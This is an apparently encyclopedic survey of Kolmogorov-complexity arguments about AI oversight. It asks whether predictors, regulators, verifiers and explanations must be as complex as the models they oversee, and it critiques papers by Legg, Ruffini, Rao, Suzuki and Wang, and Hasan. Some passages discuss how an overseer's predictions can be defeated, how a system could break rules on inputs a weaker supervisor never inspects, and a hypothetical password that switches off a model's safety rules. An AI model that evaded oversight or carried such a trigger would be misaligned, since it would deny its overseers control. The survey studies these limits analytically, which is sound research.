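When a pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a million bits, the K of the output is at most a few thousand bits. Because the generator is fast, K^t is equally low for any reasonable time limit t. Someone who knows the seed can quickly prove that the string is simple, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient compressor can shorten it without the seed. Adding a time limit therefore makes the measure computable but, under the same assumption, still intractable.

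Failing to compress a string of unknown origin, such as a model's weights or output, is not evidence that the string has high Kolmogorov complexity.

### Measures for observers with limited computation

Some recent work instead studies how much structure an observer with limited computing power could find. Compression and learning are closely related here. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) turns any code into a probability distribution by giving each string x a weight proportional to 2^(−c(x)), where c(x) is the length of its codeword. If these lengths are close to K, the distribution is a good model of the source, and the bound on its error includes the length of the shortest program that can sample from the source. A compressor that came close to K would therefore also be a powerful learner.

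Fortnow proves a limit on models that compute their probabilities efficiently and never give any output an extremely small probability, a description he argues neural networks roughly fit. If such a model predicts a pseudorandom generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution, which treats all strings as equally likely, then it must be almost identical to the uniform distribution. With the 256-bit seed, encoding the output by the uniform distribution uses 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 more bits on average than the best possible code. Fortnow's proof implies that no such model can reduce this excess by more than a negligible amount, even with more training data. Like the argument about compressors, his result depends on the security of the generator.

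Epiplexity, the measure by Finzi and colleagues, counts only the model part of a time-limited description. The best model a time-limited observer can find for pseudorandom bits is trivial, so epiplexity is close to zero and nearly all of the million bits count as random data. This accurately describes what an efficient learner could extract from the string, but it does not estimate K.

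## Whether an overseer must be as complex as the system it oversees

An overseer is anything that watches over another system, such as a program that screens a model's replies, a second model, or a person. Whether an overseer must be at least as complex as the system depends on its task, which may be to predict the system's outputs, to control their effects, or to verify that they have a stated property. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, such a requirement would mean that a system of n bits needs an overseer of about n bits.

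### Predicting a system

The main results on prediction date from 2006. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, treats the system as a program that prints an endless sequence of bits. The sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far, guesses the next one and always halts, however long that takes. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, even if nobody can tell which wrong guess was the last.

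For every predictor p, there is a sequence about as simple as p on which all of p's guesses are wrong:

1. Run p on the empty string and print the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on the bits printed so far and again print the opposite.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. Guessing at random does not help the predictor, because the program can estimate how likely p is to guess each bit and print the less likely one, which keeps p's success rate at about one half or lower.

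If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats p must have complexity greater than n. That sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about 1,000 bits itself.

A predictor of slightly more than n bits can learn to predict any infinite sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. Legg describes one that stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess the bit that follows the first k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data so far, and guesses that program's next bit. When k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1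 bits, and those that print a different sequence have already failed to match the data, so the guess is correct. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, the predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant for the rest of its code.

This proves that the predictor exists without providing a way to build it. If a program could compute h from n, the predictor would need only the few bits that state n, which would contradict the lower bound. Legg also proves that, for large n, a formal theory cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor.

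There are also individual sequences that no short predictor can learn. Legg constructs one by combining all predictors shorter than n bits into a larger one, which always follows the predictor with the fewest errors so far. He then chooses a sequence that the combined predictor keeps getting wrong. Whichever short predictor has the fewest errors keeps making more, so all of them make infinitely many and none learns the sequence. The combined predictor must contain the number of valid short predictors, which takes about n bits, so the sequence has a complexity of about n plus a logarithmic term.

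### What this means for systems that run fast

High complexity alone does not make a sequence hard to predict. Suppose a system prints a million stored coin flips and then zeros forever. Its complexity is about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no more errors once the flips end. If the system instead repeats the million bits endlessly, a short program that looks for repeating blocks makes about half a million errors during the first pass and can then copy the pattern. The predictor does not have to start with the million bits, because it reads them from the system's output.

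Legg also describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all n beyond some point. After reading n bits, it does the following:

1. Run each program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and agree with the n bits read so far.
3. Guess the next bit of the shortest program that remains, using alphabetical order to break ties. If none remains, guess 1.

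Once n is large enough, the remaining programs always include one, q, that prints the sequence in time. Each program ahead of q can then cause at most one more error, because after a wrong prediction it no longer agrees with the data.

Any system people can run in practice meets the time condition. A model that spends 10^15 steps on each bit meets it from about the 56th bit onward. The same search works for a deterministic model that answers questions, if the predictor also reads the questions. By contrast, sequences that no short predictor can predict must take 2^n steps or more to compute for infinitely many n. This also holds for computable limits that grow much faster than 2^n, and Legg calls these sequences practically impossible to compute.

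The fixed predictor is just as impractical. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. At a billion billion steps per second, this would take more than 10^35 years. The predictor may also make an enormous number of errors before it succeeds. If q has 1,000 bits, up to about 2^1,000 programs come before it, and the predictor could make one error for each.

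For fast systems, the claim weakens to a trade-off between length and time. The program that p fails to predict only has to run p and reverse its answer, so it takes barely longer than p does. Legg points out that the lower bound therefore also holds for complexity measures that include computing time. Suppose that p learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate within a given time limit. Then p must either be about n bits long or be about as slow as the limit allows. An overseer can therefore be much shorter than the systems it predicts, but it may have to run for far longer than they do.

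The construction also needs a copy of the overseer's program, or something equivalent. A system without access to the overseer would print the defeating sequence only by coincidence.

### Controlling a system

Controlling a system does not always require predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. But in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that control does require a model, a result known as the good regulator theorem.

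In the theorem, the states of a system occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator picks an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which roughly means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its behavior can be described by a mapping h from states to actions.

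The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always took the action that led to the more common outcome, the entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. This leaves one action for each state, which is the mapping h.

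Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that copies the system's state to its output would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the exact state. A constant mapping also counts as a model. If closing a valve stops a leak whatever happens upstream, "keep the valve closed" is an optimal regulator with a complexity of a few bits.

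The theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and call these unnecessarily complex. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, add that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. This matters for oversight, which usually aims to keep a system within acceptable limits. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes with a random component, but not to regulators that are only good enough.

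Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as possible. Its information must arrive in two parts, so that it has to remember what it needs from the first part until the second arrives. The second part determines which problem the regulator faces, and the range of possible problems must be wide enough for any relevant difference in the first part to matter. The regulator's memory must then be equivalent to its probabilities for the state of the system, given the first part. But these probabilities can be very simple even if the system is not. For example, if a trillion-bit program sets a switch to on or off, the probability that the switch is on is a single number.

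Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever a regulator keeps a system within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. However, these beliefs may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that everything is as it should be. The theorem therefore sets no minimum complexity for a regulator.

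Ashby's law of requisite variety does not set a minimum Kolmogorov complexity for an overseer. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's version, only the state complexity of the controlling mechanism can reduce the variety of outcomes, but a mechanism can have many states or responses without a long program. For example, a regulator that responds to every 1,000-bit disturbance by flipping each bit has 2^1,000 different responses and a very short program.

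### Ruffini's version

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restates the idea in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. A world W and a regulator R are programs that exchange signals for N steps, while the world produces a readout of N bits, such as a record of temperatures. Let a be the complexity of the readout with the regulator on, and b its complexity when the regulator sends only zeros. All complexities are conditional on N. The gap is

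Δ = b − a,

and R counts as a good regulator if Δ is positive, which means that it makes the readout simpler. In this framework, R contains a model of W if the two have positive algorithmic mutual information I(W:R).

Now suppose that someone observes the readout x and asks which pair of programs produced it. If each pair starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(W,R)), Ruffini proves that

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R) − Δ),

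where C is a constant. The derivation has four steps:

1. By the coding theorem, all programs that print x have a total weight of about 2^(−a). One pair's share of that total is therefore about 2^(a − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. Without the regulator's help, W produces a readout of complexity b, so K(W) is at least b minus a constant.
4. The pair's share is therefore at most a constant times 2^(a − b + I(W:R) − K(R)). Leaving out K(R) can only raise this limit, and the result is the bound above.

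If the gap is 100 bits and the pair shares 10 bits, for example, its probability is at most C · 2^(−90).

Ruffini then concludes that pairs with little shared information are also improbable as a group. He claims that the probability that I(W:R) is at most Δ − k is no more than a constant times 2^(−k). This tail bound does not follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, and there can be exponentially many pairs.

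Worlds with an off switch are a counterexample. For every string s of N bits, let W_s be a world that prints s when it receives zeros and only zeros when it receives ones. Let R be a regulator that always sends ones.

- With R on, the readout is N zeros, so a is a small constant.
- With R off, the readout is s. For most strings s, b is about N, and so is the gap Δ.
- R has a very short program, so it can share only a few bits with any of these worlds.
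- Each pair has a weight of about 2^(−N), up to a constant factor. There are 2^N such pairs, so their combined probability stays above a fixed positive number, however large N is.

For large N, the tail bound would require the total probability of these pairs to be close to zero. The same worlds are counterexamples to another of Ruffini's claims, that pairs with a joint complexity of at least K(x) + k have a total probability of at most a constant times 2^(−k). Only a comparison between individual pairs still holds. If two pairs explain the same readout and have the same K(W) and the same K(R), each additional bit of shared information doubles a pair's probability, up to a constant factor.

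Even if the tail bound were true, it would not show that a regulator must be as complex as its world. Two programs cannot share more information than the simpler one contains, up to a constant. If I(W:R) had to be close to Δ, the regulator would need at least about Δ bits, which is the amount by which it simplifies the readout. The world could still be a trillion bits more complex than the regulator. Ruffini says that a model in this sense need not be a copy, and counts an on/off thermostat as a regulator with a very compressed model of the room and the weather.

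The gap is also hard to measure. Ruffini suggests estimating a and b with the same file compressor, but a compressor gives only an upper bound on each, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true gap. For example, if the unregulated readout is pseudorandom, the estimate of b is far too high.

### Verifying a stated property

Unlike Legg's predictor, which receives only outputs, a verifier can take the system's code and weights as input, so it does not have to contain any information about the system.

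Suppose that a system f accepts inputs of 1,000 bits and always halts. Let the specification be a program S that reads an input and a reply, and reports whether the reply is allowed. The following program checks whether f ever gives a forbidden reply:

1. Go through all inputs of 1,000 bits.
2. Run f on each input, and run S on the input and the reply.
3. Reject f if any reply is forbidden. Otherwise accept it.

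Call this verifier V. Its length gives the bound

K(V) ≤ K(S) + 17 + c,

where 17 bits are enough to state the number 1,000. The complexity of f does not appear in the formula. The same short program works for a thermostat controller and for a model with 1.12 trillion bits of weights, and it never gives a wrong answer. For verification, the claim that an overseer must be as complex as the system is therefore false.

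The verifier has to run the system 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times, which would take too long on any computer. The method can be practical for smaller domains. With 40-bit inputs and a thousandth of a second per run, 1,000 machines would finish in about 13 days.

The complexity of the specification does set a lower limit. Suppose that "no answer" is always an allowed reply, and that V accepts exactly those systems that comply with S. To find out whether a reply b to an input a is allowed, one can build a test system that replies b to a and gives no answer to anything else. V accepts the test system exactly when b is allowed. A program for S can therefore consist of V and some fixed instructions, which means that

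K(S) ≤ K(V) + c.

The verifier is almost exactly as complex as the specification, however complex the system is. A rule such as "never write more than 100 words" has a tiny specification. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "never help anyone cause serious harm", and it could turn out to be longer than the system.

### Proof checkers and certificates

In some cases, the developer of a system can do the difficult work in advance and supply a certificate, such as a formal proof that f never gives a forbidden reply. A proof checker confirms that each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The checker has to contain the axioms and the rules, but it takes the system, the specification and the proof as inputs, so it is the same length whether the proof has ten lines or ten billion.

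A proof can be short even if the system is enormous. Suppose the last step of f runs S on every reply and replaces any forbidden one with "no answer". The proof only has to show that no reply can bypass this step and that "no answer" is allowed. It then covers all 2^1,000 inputs without analysing the weights that produced the original reply.

Even a very long certificate adds almost no complexity once f and S are given. If a proof exists, a program of fixed length can find one by checking all possible proofs in order. The conditional complexity of the first proof it finds, given f and S, is at most a constant that covers the axioms and the search instructions. The certificate is still useful because the search could take far longer than anyone can wait.

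However, a proof checker may reject safe systems. If the developer cannot find a proof, or the proof is too long to check, the system fails even if it would never give a forbidden reply.

### The regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that people can trust a formal proof only as much as they trust the verifier that checked it. That verifier can also contain mistakes, so it needs checking by another, and so on without end. Further checks can raise the probability that the proof is correct but never bring it to 100 per cent. In practice, the chain usually ends with a human, whose internal workings nobody can currently verify.

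This is a sound argument against absolute certainty, but it does not imply that verifiers must be complex. Each verifier in a chain can be simpler than the last. A proof checker can verify a property of a very large model, and people can read the checker's code. Independent checks also reduce the remaining doubt quickly. If two checkers each miss one faulty proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Real checkers may share errors, for instance because their programmers misunderstood the same rule, so the improvement may be smaller.

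Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that an adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI. The argument is that a weaker supervisor can inspect only part of the system's behaviour, so the system could break the rules in the part it can't inspect. To represent all the behaviour of a system that can carry out any computation, a supervisor must also be able to carry out any computation. The supervisor is then an AGI that needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. On this view, the problem also affects methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge assess them.

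The inference from universal computation to general intelligence is weak. Almost every programming language, even one as small as binary lambda calculus, can express any computation. The exhaustive verifier described above must also be able to run any program, but it has no general intelligence in the ordinary sense. Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes AGI from narrow AI by the expressive power of their logic, so this distinction can class such a simple program with AGI. The proof that the regress never ends also depends on every supervisor modifying itself, and a fixed proof checker does not.

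Checking one property may also require much less than general ability. The proof that a system can evade a weaker supervisor covers supervisors that observe only its behaviour on a limited set of inputs chosen in advance, so the system can break the rules unnoticed on any other input. But a supervisor that reads the code can confirm, without testing any inputs, that every reply passes through a filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide structural properties of a program, but sets them aside because safety concerns what a system does. However, a structural property, such as passing every reply through a filter, can guarantee a behavioural one.

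Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that exhaustive search can verify a single fixed, finite system. Systems that rewrite themselves are more difficult. Under the paper's assumptions, no algorithm of any length can decide for every such system whether its next version will still be safe, so a more complex supervisor would not solve the problem. But a supervisor can avoid having to decide every case by keeping the current version running until the system provides a proof that the new version is safe. A short proof checker is enough to enforce this rule, although it will also block safe changes for which nobody can find a proof.

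## Whether an explanation can be simpler than the model it explains

A verifier for one stated property can be far shorter than the model it checks. An explanation of everything the model does is harder to shorten, because a reader should be able to work out the model's replies from it. Rao treats such an explanation as a second function g, with the same input and output spaces as the model f, and counts it as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is at most a threshold k. The explanation's error is the distance between the outputs of f and g, either on average over typical inputs or at the worst single input. Rao writes κ_f(δ) for the lowest complexity of any explanation with an error of at most δ.

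### The complexity gap theorem

According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation with a lower K than the model gives a different output for at least one input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f for every input. Then g and f are the same function.
2. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f.
3. So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(g) is lower.

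Rao requires the gap in complexity to exceed a constant, but the proof works for a gap of one bit. The proof uses almost nothing about programs, and it works for any other measure that gives each function a single value, since functions with different values cannot be the same. The theorem does not show where the two functions differ, how often, or whether the difference matters.

Suppose that a model follows a simple rule on every 1,000-bit input except one, chosen by coin flips. The exception adds about 1,000 bits to the model's K, so the simple rule, used as an explanation, leaves a gap of about 1,000 bits. It is wrong on only one input out of 2^1,000. That error is unimportant if the model merely words its reply differently there, but the exception may be the most important fact about the model if the input is a password that switches off its safety rules. The gap is about the same in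 both cases. Conversely, an explanation that reverses all of a model's yes-or-no answers is wrong on every input, yet its K is almost the same as the model's.

Rao also considers the average error of explanations of a function whose yes-or-no answer to each n-bit question is chosen by coin flip. He claims that, with high probability, every explanation at least slightly more than n bits shorter than the full table of 2^n answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the questions. This cannot be right, because an explanation that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" to the remaining questions is wrong on only about an eighth of all questions. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which adds up the chances of success over all explanations of up to k bits. That sum is small only if k is below about 18 per cent of 2^n.

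Even after the correction, if the answers to all 40-bit questions are random, any explanation shorter than about 198 billion bits is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the questions. But the result applies to functions picked at random, which is not how training picks them.

### Smooth functions and local explanations

In many models, similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Rao therefore considers functions of d numbers between 0 and 1 whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. A table can explain any such function:

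1. Divide the input space into small cubes, with m along each side and m^d in total.
2. Store the model's output at the centre of each cube.
3. For any input, return the value stored for its cube.

The error is at most L√d/(2m). If L is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, a function of two numbers needs 8 cubes along each side, or 64 in total. A function of ten numbers needs 16 along each side, or about 1.1 trillion.

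Rao concludes that accurate explanations become exponentially more complex as the number of inputs grows. The table gives only an upper bound, however, and Rao's supporting lower bound is wrong. Under that bound, the worst-case error of a k-bit explanation is at least proportional to L/2^(k/d), but a function that always returns 0 meets the smoothness condition and has an exact explanation of a few bits. Rao's proof assumes that the function changes as much as the condition allows. Even if the formula were correct, k would grow only in proportion to d.

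A counting argument gives a correct version of the claim. With L = 1 and ten inputs, dividing the space into 4 cubes along each side gives 1,048,576 cubes. A function can rise to 0.125 or fall to −0.125 at the centre of each cube and return to 0 by the edge. There are 2^1,048,576 such functions, and any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are too few short programs to explain them all, so most of these functions have no explanation of that accuracy much shorter than a million bits. The hardest smooth functions therefore need exponentially long explanations, but a particular trained model may not be one of them.

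Real data often vary in far fewer ways than their number of dimensions suggests. Rao shows that if a model's typical inputs lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a 1,000-dimensional space, the exponent in the upper bound is 10 instead of 1,000. This bound covers only the average error on typical inputs, so the explanation can still be wrong about unusual inputs, including those an attacker would try.

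A local explanation covers only the inputs within some distance r of a chosen one. It never needs to be more complex than a global explanation, since any global explanation also works locally. Rao claims that its complexity grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. This is correct if r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes by at most δ and a single number is enough. Rao's program divides a larger neighbourhood into small regions and returns the right value for each, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. There can be about (Lr/δ)^d of them, so the complexity can again grow exponentially with d.

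Rao uses the result to account for the success of LIME and SHAP, two common methods for explaining individual predictions, but the proof supports this only for small neighbourhoods. An accurate explanation of the model near one harmless input also does not show how the model responds to a password far from that input.

### The regulatory claim

Rao concludes that regulators cannot pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error at the same time. Rao argues that unrestricted capabilities allow K(f) to grow without limit, and that once K(f) exceeds what a person can grasp, every interpretable explanation has some error. This error is supposed to become significant as the gap widens.

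The last step does not follow. Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error is the smallest distance between any output of f and a different possible output. Neither K(f) nor k appears in the bound, so it does not grow with the gap between them. For yes-or-no answers, the bound means only that at least one answer is wrong, which was already established. For outputs that can be any real number, the bound is zero.

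A model's K can grow enormously while an explanation's average error stays the same. Suppose a model follows a simple rule unless the first 20 bits of its input are all zero, in which case it gives a stored yes-or-no answer chosen by coin flip. It stores about a million answers if inputs are 40 bits long and about 1.1 trillion if they are 60 bits long. In both cases, an explanation that gives the simple rule and answers "no" to all the exceptions is wrong on about one in two million inputs.

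The claim holds if "negligible" means the explanation is never wrong, but then it already follows from the gap theorem for any model whose K exceeds the human limit. A more capable model also does not necessarily have a higher K, since a short program can play perfect chess.

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may make contradictory demands, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But people can interpret an output without an exact copy of the model's behaviour. Rao's recommendations include setting stricter error limits for riskier applications and requiring explanations only for the inputs that matter for a given purpose, which would be reasonable even without the theorem.

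Uncomputability becomes a problem when someone applies the framework to a particular model. To show that a requirement is achievable, a developer can produce a short program and test its accuracy. But a developer who claims that no adequate explanation exists has to prove that κ_f(δ) is greater than k. The model is a perfect explanation of itself, so κ_f(δ) is never greater than K(f), and the proof would also establish that K(f) is greater than k. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof when k is above the threshold L. The argument for strings carries over, because a program that found such a proof could run the model that the proof names.

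### Whether a short program is easy to understand

A short program can be useless as an explanation, although Rao describes K as the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. Reading the program for perfect chess doesn't explain why a particular move is good, and AlphaZero's training code contains nothing about openings or sacrifices. To use either as an explanation, a person would have to follow far too many steps.

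The threshold k also depends on the reference machine, and a reader's knowledge works like a library that programs can use without getting longer. The word "inflation" is enough for an economist, but someone else needs a page of explanation. The conditional complexity K(g|y), where y is everything the reader knows, would be closer to what Rao wants to measure, but nobody can write y down.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make the weaker assumption that shortness is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable. At a typical speed of 238 words a minute, a person reading day and night would cover about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter. Its weights completely determine its behaviour, but reading them would take seven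 years.

Suzuki and Wang answer the objection that a long but regular text can be easy to understand by saying that such a text has a short equivalent. Their reply does not cover long texts that people consult in parts. A reader can understand one encyclopedia article without reading the whole encyclopedia, and an explanation of a model could have the same form.

### Two lower bounds on a faithful explanation

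Suzuki and Wang study explanations with no error. They describe an AI system by the probability Q(y|x) that it gives output y for input x. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute these probabilities to any precision. They measure performance by the average of −log Q(y|x) over the inputs and outputs that occur in the system's environment. Lower values are better, and a system performs best if Q equals the true distribution P.

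An obvious approach starts from the complexity of P. If the explanation is shorter than this complexity by more than a constant, Q cannot equal P, so the system falls short of the best performance. This is the gap theorem again, and Suzuki and Wang prove that it has little force. The explanation can be shorter than the complexity of P by any number of bits while the performance is as close to the best as one likes:

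1. Let Q be a simple distribution over all strings that ignores the input and has a short explanation.
2. Choose a string s with a complexity of, for example, a million bits.
3. Let P be the same as Q, except that P moves a tiny probability d from a simple string to s.
4. Anyone with a program for P can find s by comparing P with Q, so P is at least about as complex as s.
5. The loss in performance from using Q is at most proportional to d², so a small enough d makes it negligible.

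Almost all of the complexity of P comes from an output that practically never occurs.

Suzuki and Wang therefore replace the complexity of P with the average complexity of individual outputs, given their inputs. They use plain complexity, C. If e is a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to input x, and |e| is its length in bits, then for every output y

−log Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

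where c is a constant. The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. From e, one can compute the probabilities of all outputs and use them to give y a codeword of about −log Q(y|x) bits, much as in arithmetic coding. The explanation and the codeword together produce y from x, so they cannot be much shorter than C(y|x).

For example, suppose the right reply has a complexity of 10,000 bits given the question, and the model gives it a probability of 2^(−2,000). Ignoring the constant, a faithful explanation then needs at least about 7,970 bits, or about 1,140 characters of plain English text.

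The same inequality holds for averages over all inputs and outputs. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful, and that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete.

The inequality is correct but too weak for this conclusion. C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant, so the bound never requires an explanation much longer than a single reply, and anyone who can read the reply can read that much. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 unrelated answers of 1,000 random bits each. An explanation of the whole model needs about a million bits, but the inequality requires only about 1,000. Treating all the questions as one input and all the answers as one output would strengthen the bound. The left side would then be close to the sum that the minimum description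 length principle minimises. But applying the stronger bound would require proving that the answers have high complexity, and Chaitin's theorem again limits how high a complexity can be proved.

The bound also shrinks when many replies are acceptable. Much of C(y|x) then comes from the choice among them, which −log Q(y|x) already counts. Suzuki and Wang show that the average complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount, but in their example the environment always produces the same complex string. For ordinary language, nobody knows how large the excess is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing their measure in practice. They suggest that language is complex in the required sense, on the grounds that only large models have written good text so far. This is evidence that people have not found a small program for the task, but one may still exist.

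### Compact proofs of model performance

A different line of research measures explanations by what they help to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs. The researchers found that the attention mechanism gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the model copies the number with the most weight to its output.

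They used this account to write programs that read a model's weights and compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the guarantee holds for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Testing all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A shorter proof shows that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and use worst-case bounds for everything the approximations leave out.

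| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a more careful way of bounding sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for models that the approximation fitted more closely, so an inaccurate explanation measurably weakens the guarantee.

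These measurements avoid the difficulties with K, because anyone can count the operations and recompute the guarantee. But they measure something different from K, since the program that tests every input has a low K but takes the most operations. The figures also cover only the 102 proof strategies the researchers used, so a shorter proof with a better guarantee may exist for the same models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to test explanations that researchers found by other methods. In this test, the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's efficiency measures the explanation's simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a 2025 follow-up by Wu and colleagues on networks that had learned group operations, such as addition on a clock face. In that study, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee with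 a proof of the same length.

More detail does not always help in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tested circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a part of a network that is meant to account for one of its abilities. As the circuits grew, their accuracy on the target class rose and then fell, because larger circuits included features that belonged to other classes. In Rao's framework, a higher complexity limit can never make the best possible explanation worse, since the simpler ones remain available, but a real method may not find that explanation.

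The main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is the accumulation of small errors. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a proof for networks with many layers. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. The proof limits the error in each layer to the previous layer's limit times a factor, plus a new error. If that factor were 2 in every layer, an error in the first layer could grow 1,024-fold over the next ten layers.

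## Whether Chaitin's theorem rules out certifying complex behaviour as safe

The guarantees in compact proofs weakened because small errors accumulated, and better methods might reduce that problem. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that certification also faces a limit that no method can remove, because Chaitin's theorem prevents any fixed verifier from certifying all safe cases once their complexity is high enough. Hasan's theorem is correct, but the conclusion about certification does not follow from it.

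### Hasan's argument

Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x with three parts: the input, the system's output, and a formal policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a self-driving car. The string is therefore a transcript with a policy attached, and its complexity is not that of the system's whole behaviour. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The verifier is a sound formal theory T with a proof checker, and to certify x is to give a proof of P(x) in T. The argument has four steps:

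1. Compliant strings are plentiful. For some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply.
2. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m − d. At each of these lengths, at least one compliant string therefore has a complexity of m − d or more.
3. For all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) is greater than n".
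4. Therefore no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

The assumption in step 1 is mild. If one string in a thousand complies, d is about 10. Step 2 is the usual counting argument. Hasan proves step 3 with the same search through proofs used to prove Chaitin's theorem, but it also follows directly from the theorem. A theory that proved "P(x) and K(x) is greater than n" would also prove "K(x) is greater than n", which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Step 3 doesn't depend on the policy, and would still be true if P(x) were replaced by "2 + 2 = 4".

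### Why the corollary does not follow

Step 4 fails because a theory that cannot prove two claims together may still be able to prove one of them. Suppose the policy is "the last bit is 0". Half of the strings of every length comply, so step 1 holds with d = 1. A string of a million coin tosses that ends in 0 almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but checking its last bit is enough to prove that it complies. Even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory, can prove compliance for every compliant string. However, no theory can prove that a string's complexity exceeds that theory's threshold.

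The same is true of every policy that a program can check. If a program that always halts can tell whether x complies, a record of its run on x can serve as a proof, and Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to verify each step. Hasan's own example of stopping distance is one such policy. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so it complies if the encoded scene has 60 metres of clear road. The scene may also include a camera image with millions of bits of noise, which makes K(x) very high, but the proof uses only the speed, the braking rate and the length of clear road. The car could still crash if a sensor had measured the distance wrongly, but that risk is unrelated to complexity.

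Even when no program can check a policy, every compliant case may still have a proof. If the output is itself a program and the policy requires it to halt, a record of its run proves that it complies. If the policy instead requires the program to run forever, every sound theory misses some compliant programs, but high complexity is not the reason:

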